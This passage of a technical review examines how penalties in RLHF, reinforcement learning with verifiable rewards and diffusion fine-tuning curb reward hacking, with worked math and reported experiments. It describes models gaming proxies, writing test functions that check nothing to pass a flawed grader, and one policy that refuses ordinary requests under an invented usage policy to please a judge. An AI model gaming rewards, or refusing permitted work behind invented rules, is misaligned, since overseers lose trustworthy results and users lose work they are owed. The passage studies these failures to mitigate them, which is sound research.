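A feature that carries information about quality is a harder case. Suppose q and e now correlate at +0.5, as they might if thorough answers tend to be long. With the KL penalty alone, quality drifts by 1.5, partly because the reward for length raises it. A strict penalty on e cuts that to 1. If f is harmless, targeting helps only when each unit of e does more harm than losing half a unit of quality. Below that level, the policy ends up worse than with the KL penalty alone.

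The remaining condition concerns unlisted exploits. At a correlation of −0.5, suppressing e raised the drift in f from 0.5 to 0.75. At zero correlation it would have had no effect on f, and at +0.5 it would have cut the drift in f from 1.5 to 0.75, so penalizing one exploit can also reduce others that are positively correlated with it. Targeting can still be better overall when the correlation is negative. In the original example, it removes 0.5 units of e and adds 0.25 units of f, which reduces total harm at the same β unless a unit of f is more than twice as harmful as a unit of e.

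Designers could estimate the decisive covariance by having people rate a sample of the reference model's outputs and checking whether the feature correlates with low ratings. But if these raters like padding as much as the annotators whose labels trained the reward model, designers will wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### Nonlinear rewards

Real reward models are not linear in any short list of features. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the drift for any reward. In the notation used here, with the subscript 0 marking the reference model,

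drift(φ) = Cov₀(φ, exp(r/β)) / E₀[exp(r/β)]

When β is large, this is approximately Cov₀(φ, r)/β, which equals Σa/β in the linear model. The linear result is therefore a good guide to the early or weak stage of training under any reward. A feature drifts very little if it barely varies in the reference model's outputs, however much it increases the reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several answers from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

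But stronger optimization can reverse the direction of drift. In another invented case, half of the reference model's answers agree with the user's mistake. The correcting answers all score 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth is flattering and scores 4. Agreeing answers average only 0.4, and at β = 4 their share falls slightly, to 48%. Lowering β to 1 raises it to 70%, because the exponential then gives most of the weight to the few high scores.

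A reward edit based on regression would fail badly here. The regression coefficient for agreement is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so "removing" the feature adds 0.6 to every agreeing answer, and at β = 1 agreement climbs to 81%. Shapira and colleagues derive the correction that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary optimum. It subtracts a constant from the score of every agreeing answer:

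s = max{0, β · log(M₁/M₀)}

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers and M₀ the same average over its correcting ones. In the invented case this gives s = 0.85 at β = 1 and returns agreement to 50%. At β = 4 it gives zero, since agreement was already falling.

This correction lowers every agreeing answer equally, so the proportions among them are the same as without it, and the flattering tenth still grows to 86% of the agreeing answers. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against a noisy detector may teach the policy to exploit the detector's errors. They present the correction as theory and do not test it in a training run.

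The covariance test for targeting still holds, but only locally. If training subtracts a little more of a feature φ from the reward, the average true reward v changes at the rate −Cov(φ, v)/β, where the covariance is taken over the current policy's outputs. In the linear-Gaussian model, this covariance stays constant during training, so one check at the start is enough. With a nonlinear reward, it can change, and a penalty that raised the average true reward early on can later lower it.

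Lamparth and colleagues added a squared term, γe², to the linear terms of a reward. They used a separate audit sample to estimate the coefficient to remove. When the feature averaged zero in that sample, the squared term made the edit's side effects larger, by 25% at γ = 0.4 and β = 4, but never reversed them. The composition of the sample mattered much more. With γ = 1 and the same reward model, reference model and method, shifting the feature's average in the audit sample from 0 to −1.5 changed the estimated coefficient from 1 to −1.4 and the edit's effect on the true reward from −0.10 to +0.14. A drift penalty avoids this problem because it measures the feature on the policy's own outputs.

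But a penalty on the average can miss a change in spread. If the proxy includes 0.4e² and β = 1, the variance of e rises from 1 to 5 even when a strict penalty holds its average at zero. The policy then writes far more answers that are heavily padded or heavily clipped, but the measured drift is still zero. Diamant and Trippe (2026), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning*, penalize differences in the whole distribution of a feature. They tuned a molecule generator toward the chemical fragments found in 174 known antibiotics. For a given KL divergence from the starting model, matching the full distribution came closer to the target than matching the average did. The molecules' scaffolds and general physical properties also moved toward those of antibiotics, although training did not target them. The experiment had no proxy reward to exploit, so it supports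 the method of measurement but does not show that exploitation would fall.

Curvature in the true reward can favor the uniform penalty. Suppose the worked example keeps its linear proxy, but the harm from each exploit grows with its square, so that the true reward is q − e² − f². Under a KL penalty alone, the true reward rises and then falls as β decreases, much as in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The largest gain is 0.5, at β = 1. With a strict penalty on e, the largest gain at any β is 0.44, because two moderate exploits do less damage here than one larger exploit. Penalizing both e and f would leave drifts of (1, 0, 0) and remove the loss, so having a complete list of exploits can matter more than the strength of any single penalty.

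### Distance, direction and outside information

The worked example contains a small version of the swap argument, since the true rewards q − e and q − f are both compatible with the same proxy and reference model. The KL penalty yields 0.5 in either case. A penalty on e yields 1 in one case and 0.25 in the other, and a penalty on f does the reverse.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya and colleagues, September 2026), the source of the swap argument, states the general result for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a pass-or-fail checker called a verifier supplies the reward. The paper assumes that the verifier, the distribution of prompts and the set of correct answers stay fixed. The verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in continuous time, plus any correction a controller adds.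 The controller may use the entire training record, including prompts, answers, verdicts, model weights and gradients, but no other information about correctness.

Write p_G for the probability of a correct answer and p_H for the probability of an accepted error. Selective control means that whenever p_H is above zero,

dp_H/dt < 0 and dp_G/dt ≥ 0

By Proposition 4.3, no controller that uses only the training record can guarantee selective control under every assignment of correctness compatible with the verifier. This holds if, under at least one such assignment, the initial policy gives positive probability to both correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

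The proposition also covers a KL penalty, which limits how far p_H can move but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues show that pulling the policy toward the reference model can do harm. In their example, a prompt has two accepted answers, one right and one wrong. If the policy already favors the right answer more strongly than the reference model does, restoring the reference odds makes the wrong answer more common. The same limitation applies to gradient regularization, which penalizes the size of the reward gradient.

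The proposition covers pass-or-fail verifiers, but the swap also works with a learned reward model's graded scores, because it requires only two true rewards compatible with the same scores.

Moya and colleagues also work out when accepted errors gain ground. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in the space of model weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and let h be the share of errors among accepted answers. That share grows when

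(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The left-hand term is positive when the weight changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor errors over correct answers. A model can then pick up an exploit while learning the task. The right-hand term is never negative and, for given directions, grows with h, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The simplest case has a single prompt, one answer of each kind, and a separate weight for each answer. In that case, whichever accepted answer starts out more common gains on the other.

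To escape the limit, they use audits to find errors and build a correction that makes those errors less likely. Applied directly, the correction can also suppress correct answers, as it did at first in a small simulation. They therefore remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient. The remainder does not change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment, so any probability it takes from errors goes to correct answers. If the audits cover every error the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward's pull toward errors, p_H falls and p_G rises.

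They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with a task that requires replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. With an audit of only a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2% were correct.

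The correction is a targeted penalty that takes its direction from labeled examples instead of a named feature. Partial auditing probably worked so well because the task had one obvious exploit, so any audited error pointed in nearly the same direction as the rest. Moya and colleagues' theory allows for incomplete audits only when the gradients of the audited errors and the full set of errors align and stay aligned as the policy changes. The theory would not cover an exploit that emerges late in training and looks nothing like the audited ones.

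## Experiments with uniform penalties on image and text models

A targeted penalty takes extra work because someone has to identify the exploits first. That work is worthwhile only if the penalty outperforms the best method that doesn't require it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the usual baseline, a plain KL penalty, is not hard to beat.

### Whether a KL penalty does more than slow training

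*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Training on human-preference scores made the pictures converge on a few favored styles and colors. Training on GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains the requested objects, made backgrounds become bare or disappear. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but pictures from runs with and without the penalty showed similar exploitation at comparable rewards.

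This fits the linear model, in which β changes how far the policy moves but not the direction. However, Liang and colleagues describe the effect without measuring it, so it is limited evidence. They had more success adding a second reward. Training on GenEval and HPS together kept richer backgrounds and delayed the exploitation, although shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training.

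### Anchoring to data instead of the policy's own samples

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2025) attributes the weakness of the KL penalty to the samples used to compute it. For a diffusion model, the penalty compares the policy with the reference model on partly denoised pictures that the policy produced. As the policy changes, these pictures look less like those the reference model learned to denoise, and its predictions for them become unreliable. The two models can then make similar predictions, which keeps the penalty low, even for a picture that neither should produce. In one run with β = 0.1, the measured KL divergence leveled off midway through training, but noisy textures still appeared in the videos later.

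Their alternative, DDRL, computes the penalty on a fixed dataset. Each training step takes a picture or video from the dataset, adds known noise ε, and asks the model to predict that noise. The loss combines the prediction error with the usual reward term:

loss = ‖ε_θ(x̃_t) − ε‖² − A · log π(x_t | x_{t+1})

Here x̃_t is the noised data, ε_θ is the model's prediction, and A is the advantage of the policy's own sample divided by β. The first term is the standard loss for pretraining diffusion models. Up to a constant and the weighting of the steps, it equals a KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(data ‖ π), which grows when the policy gives too little probability to things that occur in the data.

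Ye and colleagues prove that if the reward first passes through a particular exponential transform, the optimal policy is proportional to p_data(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the familiar formula with the data distribution in place of the reference model. The version they use in practice omits the transform, and their derivation then gives p_data(y) / (μ − r(y)/β), where the constant μ makes the probabilities sum to one. Under either formula, outputs with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the data, so DDRL is still a uniform penalty.

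The DDRL experiment used Cosmos2.5, a video generator, and had two baselines, DanceGRPO without a KL penalty and Flow-GRPO with one. Fifteen researchers cast about 9,600 votes on pairs of videos without knowing which method had made them. After 256 training iterations, voters preferred the original model's videos to those of either baseline, and for Flow-GRPO this happened at KL penalty weights (β) from 0.001 to 0.1. The main comparison therefore stopped at 128 iterations and used β = 0.01.

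In text-to-video generation with the smaller model, the original model and Flow-GRPO both scored 0.408 on the training reward, while DDRL scored 0.604 and DanceGRPO scored 0.715. But DDRL's share of the votes was 10.5 percentage points higher than DanceGRPO's and 6.7 points higher than Flow-GRPO's. The reward averaged three scores, and DanceGRPO's average was high even though one of them, text alignment, fell by 16%.

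These policies had reached very different rewards, and the methods also differed in the number of denoising steps and in how strongly the prompt guided generation. An experiment with still images comes closer to a matched comparison. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render legible text. Flow-GRPO raised the text score from 0.566 to 0.845, and DDRL raised it to 0.823. Voters favored DDRL by 22.1 points. On ImageReward, a preference model not used in training, the original model scored 1.13, Flow-GRPO 1.03 and DDRL 1.14. The dataset contained only pictures made by the original model, so better data cannot explain the gain. DDRL's slightly lower text score might explain a little of it.

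Ye and colleagues also noticed that when a model's noise-prediction error on the data rose by more than 10%, its outputs were mostly exploitative. Developers could monitor this error without knowing what the exploit looks like.

### Penalizing changes in the finished pictures

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* keeps the step-by-step KL term and adds a second penalty on the distribution of finished pictures. Its method, distributional functional rewards (DFR), turns this penalty into a bonus or deduction for each picture. DFR has several versions that differ in how they measure the change in the distribution.

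The main version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let x and x′ be pictures from the policy, y and y′ pictures from the reference model, and d the distance between two pictures in the generator's compressed internal format. Then

MMD² = E[d(x, y)ᵇ] − ½ E[d(x, x′)ᵇ] − ½ E[d(y, y′)ᵇ]

with the exponent b between 0 and 2. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same. Differentiating it with respect to the policy's distribution gives the bonus for a single picture x:

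bonus(x) = average of d(x, x′)ᵇ over the policy's pictures − average of d(x, y)ᵇ over the reference model's pictures

The first average rewards a picture for differing from the policy's other outputs, which counteracts mode collapse. The second penalizes a picture for being far from what the reference model would make.

In a simple example, pictures are points on a line and b = 1. Half the reference model's pictures are at 0 and half at 4, while the policy has made four pictures, at 0, 4, 4 and 10. The picture at 0 has an average distance of 6 from the policy's other pictures and 2 from the reference pictures, so its bonus is 6 − 2 = 4. Each picture at 4 gets 1.33, and the one at 10 gets −0.67. Training subtracts the group's average, leaving 2.5, −0.17, −0.17 and −2.17, then multiplies these values by a weight λ and adds them to the advantages. The update therefore favors the kind of picture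 that the policy makes less often than the reference model does, and discourages the one unlike anything from the reference model.

A second version uses the Fréchet distance, which compares only the means and covariances of features that pretrained image networks extract. For a single feature f, with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the policy and μ₀ and σ₀ under the reference model, the distance is

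(μ − μ₀)² + (σ − σ₀)²

and the bonus for a picture is

−2(μ − μ₀) · f − (1 − σ₀/σ) · (f − μ)²

The first term is the correction produced by a squared drift penalty. If average saturation has risen, every picture loses reward in proportion to its saturation. The second term corrects the spread. If the policy's pictures have become too alike, σ is below σ₀ and unusual pictures receive a bonus. DFR applies the formula to all the features an image network provides, so it is a broad restraint, whereas a drift penalty on one chosen feature would be targeted.

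The experiments compared DFR with raising β in RAM, the fine-tuning method it builds on. Reward rises at different speeds under different settings, so the researchers evaluated each run at the first checkpoint to reach a given GenEval score. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance from the original model's pictures for the same prompt, and diversity as the average perceptual difference between pictures for one prompt. The last row of the table below shows a third version of DFR, which rewards only diversity.

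| Method | Drift at 0.95 | Diversity at 0.95 | Drift at 0.96 | Diversity at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL term, β = 1 | 132.9 | 0.163 | not reached | – |
| KL term, β = 2 | 117.0 | 0.170 | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| KL term, β = 3 | 113.2 | 0.184 | not reached | – |
| KL term, β = 4 | not reached | – | not reached | – |
| β = 2 with MMD | 111.2 | 0.200 | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| β = 2 with diversity reward | 114.6 | 0.218 | 114.5 | 0.225 |

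Raising β from 1 to 3 reduced drift considerably at the same reward, so the KL term did more than slow training. This does not directly contradict Liang and colleagues, who judged how exploited the pictures looked rather than how far they had drifted. At β = 4, however, training never reached a reward of 0.95.

At 0.95, the MMD version's advantage over the best KL setting is small. The difference in drift is within the variation between runs, and the difference in diversity barely exceeds it. At 0.96, the MMD version has clearly lower drift and 13% higher diversity. When the researchers trained for legible text instead, the MMD version again drifted less than the best KL-only run at the same reward (124.9 against 136.8), but took about a fifth longer to reach that reward. The Fréchet version gave broadly similar results.

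Low drift does not guarantee high true reward. Preference models not used in training scored DFR's images about the same as images from KL-only runs. The experiments are good evidence that a different uniform penalty can preserve more variety at a given proxy reward, but only indirect evidence that it reduces exploitation.

### KL penalties on language models

For text, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for true reward and trained smaller models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against one of these judges, which was based on Qwen3-14B and gave scores without first writing out any reasoning, using KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies exploited the judge similarly, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell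 as training went on. The sweep covered only one judge and one policy model, but it agrees with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's earlier finding that a KL penalty did not measurably raise the score from their stand-in for true reward.

In the same experiments, policies trained against judges that did write out their reasoning earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's answers, they found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a usage policy that forbade them, and then praised its own refusal. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a different judge, in a public benchmark. A held-out metric can therefore share the training reward's weaknesses, so a high score on it doesn't prove that exploitation is absent.

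In a coding task, by contrast, a KL penalty eliminated the exploit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader ran a test function and accepted the answer if the function raised no error, even if the model had written the function itself. A test function that checked nothing therefore earned the same maximum reward as a correct solution. The untrained model never used this loophole. After ordinary GRPO, the model used it and gave a wrong solution in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's request). The rate was 54% even under a prompt that forbade reward hacking.

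A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 brought the rate to zero under all four system prompts tested. It also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt.

The probability ratio from the theory may explain why the penalty stopped this exploit but not the one in the judge experiment. The loophole and a correct solution earn equal rewards, so the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model, which solves about 40% of the problems and almost never uses the loophole. An LLM judge can score an exploit above an honest answer, and the extra reward can outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

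Zhao and colleagues propose persona-preserving regularization, which applies the KL penalty in a different context. It rests on their finding that behavior learned under one system prompt often spreads to others. Across 120 fine-tuned models, it spread more widely when the training prompt produced internal activations similar to those the model has with no system prompt. They infer that models have a default persona that influences behavior in every context, and they try to protect it. The policy learns the task under a programmer prompt with no KL penalty. At the same time, it generates answers with no system prompt, and only those answers incur the penalty:

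loss = task loss (programmer prompt) + w · KL(π ‖ π₀) (no system prompt)

Averaged over the four prompts, accuracy was 39.5% before training, 44.0% after ordinary GRPO, 40.3% with the ordinary KL penalty and 44.2% with the new penalty. The new penalty also kept use of the loophole at or below 0.2% under every prompt.

Surprisingly, the exploit disappeared even under the programmer prompt, where nothing penalized it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the policy must produce the exploit by chance before training can reinforce it, and that the penalty makes this less likely. A separate experiment fits their explanation. When they taught a model to exploit visible tests by showing it examples, and then applied a similar penalty, the behavior still appeared in 74% of answers under the training prompt but fell to 11% under other prompts. The method may therefore offer little protection against an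 exploit that the original model already uses often, such as padding.

The accuracy figures come from three runs per method, and those runs differed by several points. Zhao and colleagues tested their own penalty at weights from 0.01 to 1 but report the ordinary penalty only at 0.05. Their penalty stopped the exploit even at 0.01, so a weaker ordinary penalty might also have stopped it while reducing accuracy less.

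### Gradient regularization

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to steer the policy toward regions where the proxy reward is accurate, rather than hold it near a reference model. They use the size of the reward gradient as a guide.

- Penalizing the gradient's size favors flat maxima, where a small change in the model's weights hardly changes the average reward.
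- At a flat maximum, the policy seldom produces two very similar outputs with very different proxy rewards.
- If true reward changes only gradually between similar outputs, any such pair must involve an error in the proxy.

The last step gives a bound. Call two outputs similar if they lie within a distance δ of each other, and suppose that true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let P be the probability that two outputs sampled from the policy are similar but differ by more than K in proxy reward, where K is larger than Lδ. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

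2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013. This minimum is lower when there are fewer such pairs or the gaps between them are smaller.

The proof assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, an assumption that text does not meet. It also covers only sharp errors. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could steer a policy toward a maximum that is flat but wrong, though they know of no proxy reward with this problem. A proxy reward with a steady bonus for length might have it, since the bonus raises scores gradually and need not create a sharp peak.

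Computing the penalty's exact effect on the weights would require second derivatives, so they estimate it from two ordinary gradients. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the training loss at weights θ. The procedure computes g on a batch of outputs, moves the weights a small distance ε along it, and computes the gradient again on the same outputs. The correction is

[g(θ + ε · g(θ)) − g(θ)] / ε

which measures how quickly the gradient changes in its own direction. The optimizer adds a multiple of this to the ordinary gradient and updates the original weights. In one setup the second gradient lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the outputs takes 7.4 seconds.

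One experiment tested the link between gradients and accuracy by training a summarization model against a learned reward model, with a larger reward model standing in for true reward. The gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the smaller reward model's error rose and fell together. The run periodically reset its reference model, which also reduces the gradient if training continues long enough between resets. That may be why resets do better than a weaker KL penalty with the same optimum. With Pythia 1B, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%.

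They then replaced the KL penalty with explicit gradient regularization and tuned the strength of each method separately. The instruction-following rows below show win rates against reference answers, and the math rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
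| Instructions, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, LLM judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, LLM judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based reward, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The mathematics results with an LLM judge are the strongest evidence, because the researchers could check the answers. Without a penalty, the policy learned to exploit the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The KL penalty prevented most of that drop, and gradient regularization produced accuracy 12 percentage points higher than the KL penalty did. The instruction-following results are weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers.

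### What a fair comparison has to match

The KL penalty looks very different in these experiments depending on what the researchers held equal. In the DFR experiments, the run with β = 4 never reached the required reward, but it would have looked conservative after a fixed number of steps. Comparing runs at the same proxy reward removes this advantage.

Comparing methods at equal proxy reward is unfair to a method that deliberately gives up reward earned through exploits. A policy that stops padding its answers may score lower on the proxy and still be better. Comparing them at equal KL divergence from the reference model avoids this problem, but it can underrate a method that moves far from that model in a useful direction. When researchers can measure true reward, as in the mathematics experiments, they can tune each method separately and compare the best results. Otherwise, they can learn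 more by plotting a held-out metric against both proxy reward and KL divergence than by looking at a single endpoint.

Even if a targeted penalty outperforms plain KL in a well-matched comparison, that does not show that targeting was the reason. DDRL, DFR, persona-preserving regularization and gradient regularization all outperformed plain KL in at least some tests, and none of them uses a list of exploits. A targeted method could win for similar reasons, such as making training steadier or measuring divergence on more suitable samples. To isolate the effect of targeting, researchers would need to replace the suspected feature with an irrelevant one, penalize it equally strongly, and keep the rest of the method fixed. If the advantage remained, it would not have come from choosing the right feature.

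## Experiments with targeted corrections in image generation

Targeted methods for image generators differ in how much information about the exploit they need. D²-Align learns a correction to the reward without labeled exploits. GARDO identifies pictures on which reward models disagree, and ArtifactReward learns from about 200 clean and defective pictures. Each method beat its baselines on most held-out metrics, but the baselines had usually reached a different proxy reward, and some of the gains came from parts of the methods unrelated to targeting.

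### Preference mode collapse

Chen and colleagues designed D²-Align to prevent preference mode collapse, a form of exploitation in which a generator converges on whatever look the reward model scores highest. In their examples, generators trained on HPS produced nearly the same face for portraits that should have differed, and did not follow prompts for dim lighting or black-and-white pictures. Each picture may look good on its own, so a metric that scores pictures one at a time can miss the problem.

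They therefore built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for variety, with 800 prompts for each of four properties:

- Face similarity is the average cosine similarity between face-recognition vectors of the generated portraits. Lower values mean more varied faces.
- Style coverage matches each generated painting to the most similar one in a collection of real paintings. It estimates what share of the collection an unlimited number of generated paintings would match, then divides by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.
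- Layout variety measures how little the positions of objects overlap between pictures made for the same prompt.
- Tonal variety adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across pictures.

The tonal measure captures changes in spread, which a penalty on average drift would miss.

### A learned correction to the reward

HPS scores a picture by comparing its vector with the prompt's vector, e. D²-Align shifts e before the comparison, using one learned vector b for all prompts. It first moves e in both directions along b and rescales the results to length one:

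e₊ = normalize(e + b)

e₋ = normalize(e − b)

It then starts at e₋ and goes past e₊:

ẽ = e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5

The guided reward is the cosine similarity between ẽ and the picture's vector.

In an invented example, e = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0.1, 0). A glossy picture has the vector (0.36, 0, 0.93) and a natural one has (0.31, 0.30, 0.90). HPS scores them 0.36 and 0.31, so the glossy picture ranks higher. The guided reward scores them 0.35 and 0.36, which reverses the order.

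Training has two stages. The first freezes the generator and trains b for 3,000 steps to raise the average guided reward of the generator's pictures. The second freezes b and trains the generator on the guided reward for 20 steps.

It isn't obvious why the first stage should find a useful correction, because it sees no examples of exploits and only tries to raise scores. Chen and colleagues explain the result as a suppression of the reward model's biases. An approximation for short vectors suggests another reading. If v is the picture's vector and b⊥ is the part of b perpendicular to e, then

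guided reward ≈ HPS score + (2ω − 1) · (b⊥ · v)

With ω = 1.5, the correction adds a bonus of 2 · (b⊥ · v). To raise the average bonus over the frozen generator's pictures, b has to turn toward the features those pictures share. The second stage then rewards the generator for keeping those features. If this reading is right, D²-Align edits the reward to favor typical outputs of the reference model along one direction, rather than singling out an exploit. The approximation would break down if the norm of b became large.

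The main experiment fine-tuned FLUX.1 Dev, an open image generator. The first five rows below show the original model and four methods trained on HPS alone. The last two rows show variations that help explain the result.

| Model | HPS (proxy) | GenEval | Style coverage | Face similarity | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.280 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.130 | 0.348 | 0.259 |
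| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.391 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.234 | 0.259 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with the learned vector | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.205 | 0.278 | 0.437 |
| Flow-GRPO trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.133 | 0.276 | 0.316 |

Flow-GRPO, the baseline with a KL penalty, raised HPS the most but lost about three quarters of the original model's style coverage. D²-Align raised HPS a little over half as much and ended with greater style coverage than the original, but its GenEval score for including the requested objects fell slightly. Twenty evaluators compared pictures from the original model, D²-Align and the three baselines on 100 prompts without knowing which model made each one. They chose D²-Align's picture as the best overall most often, 48.2% of the time.

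### How much of the gain comes from the direction

Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps and D²-Align's generator for 20, and they ended at different HPS scores. Flow-GRPO also used settings configured for a different reward model, PickScore, so its KL weight may have been a poor fit for HPS.

The last row of the table provides a fairer comparison because the two methods reached the same proxy reward. Here, Flow-GRPO trained on HPS together with CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and it matched D²-Align on both HPS (0.343) and GenEval (0.636). Adding an ordinary second reward therefore preserved the requested objects as well as the learned correction did. Liang and colleagues also reduced exploitation by adding a reward. D²-Align still produced more varied pictures, with nearly twice the style coverage.

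Short training may explain part of that advantage. SRPO, another baseline, also trained for 20 steps, and it too had greater style coverage than the original model. But its HPS score fell below the original's, so it had barely begun to optimize the proxy, if at all.

The cleanest test added the learned vector to DanceGRPO and changed no other settings. GenEval rose from 0.522 to 0.641 and style coverage from 0.130 to 0.205. HPS fell from 0.361 to 0.319, so the corrected run kept less than a fifth of the gain in proxy reward. Stopping ordinary DanceGRPO early, at an HPS of 0.319, might have preserved the objects just as well, but it would have been less likely to raise style coverage and tonal variety above the original model's levels, as the corrected run did.

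Chen and colleagues also replaced the learned vector with hand-picked words such as "realistic", but the learned vector did better on every metric they compared. They did not compare the learned vector with a random vector of the same length, which would show whether its particular direction matters.

There is some reason to doubt that it does. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) instead flattens the reward model, so that small changes to the picture or to the reward model's weights affect the score less. Ordinary training raised HPS but worsened other metrics and visual quality, whereas training on the flattened reward improved all the metrics. Like the gradient regularization that worked for text, this method does not target gloss or any other particular feature.

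### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

GARDO leaves the reward alone and applies the KL penalty only to pictures whose proxy reward looks spurious. To find them, He and colleagues compute a suspicion score for each picture x:

U(x) = w(x) − [w₁(x) + w₂(x)] / 2

Here w(x) is the share of pictures in the batch that x beats on the proxy reward. The terms w₁ and w₂ are the corresponding shares for two auxiliary models, ImageReward and an aesthetics score. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 20% on the auxiliary models has a suspicion score of 0.70. If it had beaten 90% and 80% on them, the score would be 0.10.

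The penalty initially applies to the most suspicious 10% of pictures. This share grows by a tenth when the average suspicion in a batch is higher than in any of the last 20 batches, and shrinks by a tenth when it is lower than in all of them. In practice, the share stayed near 10%.

GARDO needs no list of exploits, but it depends on the auxiliary models making different errors from the proxy. An exploit that all three models score highly gets a low suspicion score and is not penalized. Hong and colleagues tested both auxiliary models on their 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures. ImageReward scored the clean picture higher in 133 pairs, and the aesthetics score did so in 84, fewer than half. GARDO is therefore unlikely to catch malformed objects reliably. It can also penalize a real improvement that the auxiliary models do not measure, such as correct spelling in an otherwise plain picture.

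GARDO makes three other changes to training. It resets the reference model to the current policy whenever the KL divergence exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 steps at most. It multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by its distance from the most similar picture in the group, which rewards variety. And it no longer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that division turns tiny differences into large updates when the rewards in a group are nearly equal.

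The main experiment trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. The held-out metrics were HPSv3 and PickScore, two preference models not used in training or in choosing which pictures to penalize.

| Training | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
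| GRPO, no penalty, no division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| Uniform KL, β = 0.01, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| Gated KL and resets, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

At the same GenEval score, gating and resets prevented well over half of the HPSv3 loss seen in unpenalized training, and adding the diversity term prevented more. These runs are good evidence that GARDO reduces exploitation compared with no penalty.

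The comparison with the uniform penalty is much weaker. The uniform run had the best HPSv3 score in the table but a far lower proxy reward, so the two runs are at different points on the same trade-off. A uniform run at 0.95 might have scored above or below GARDO.

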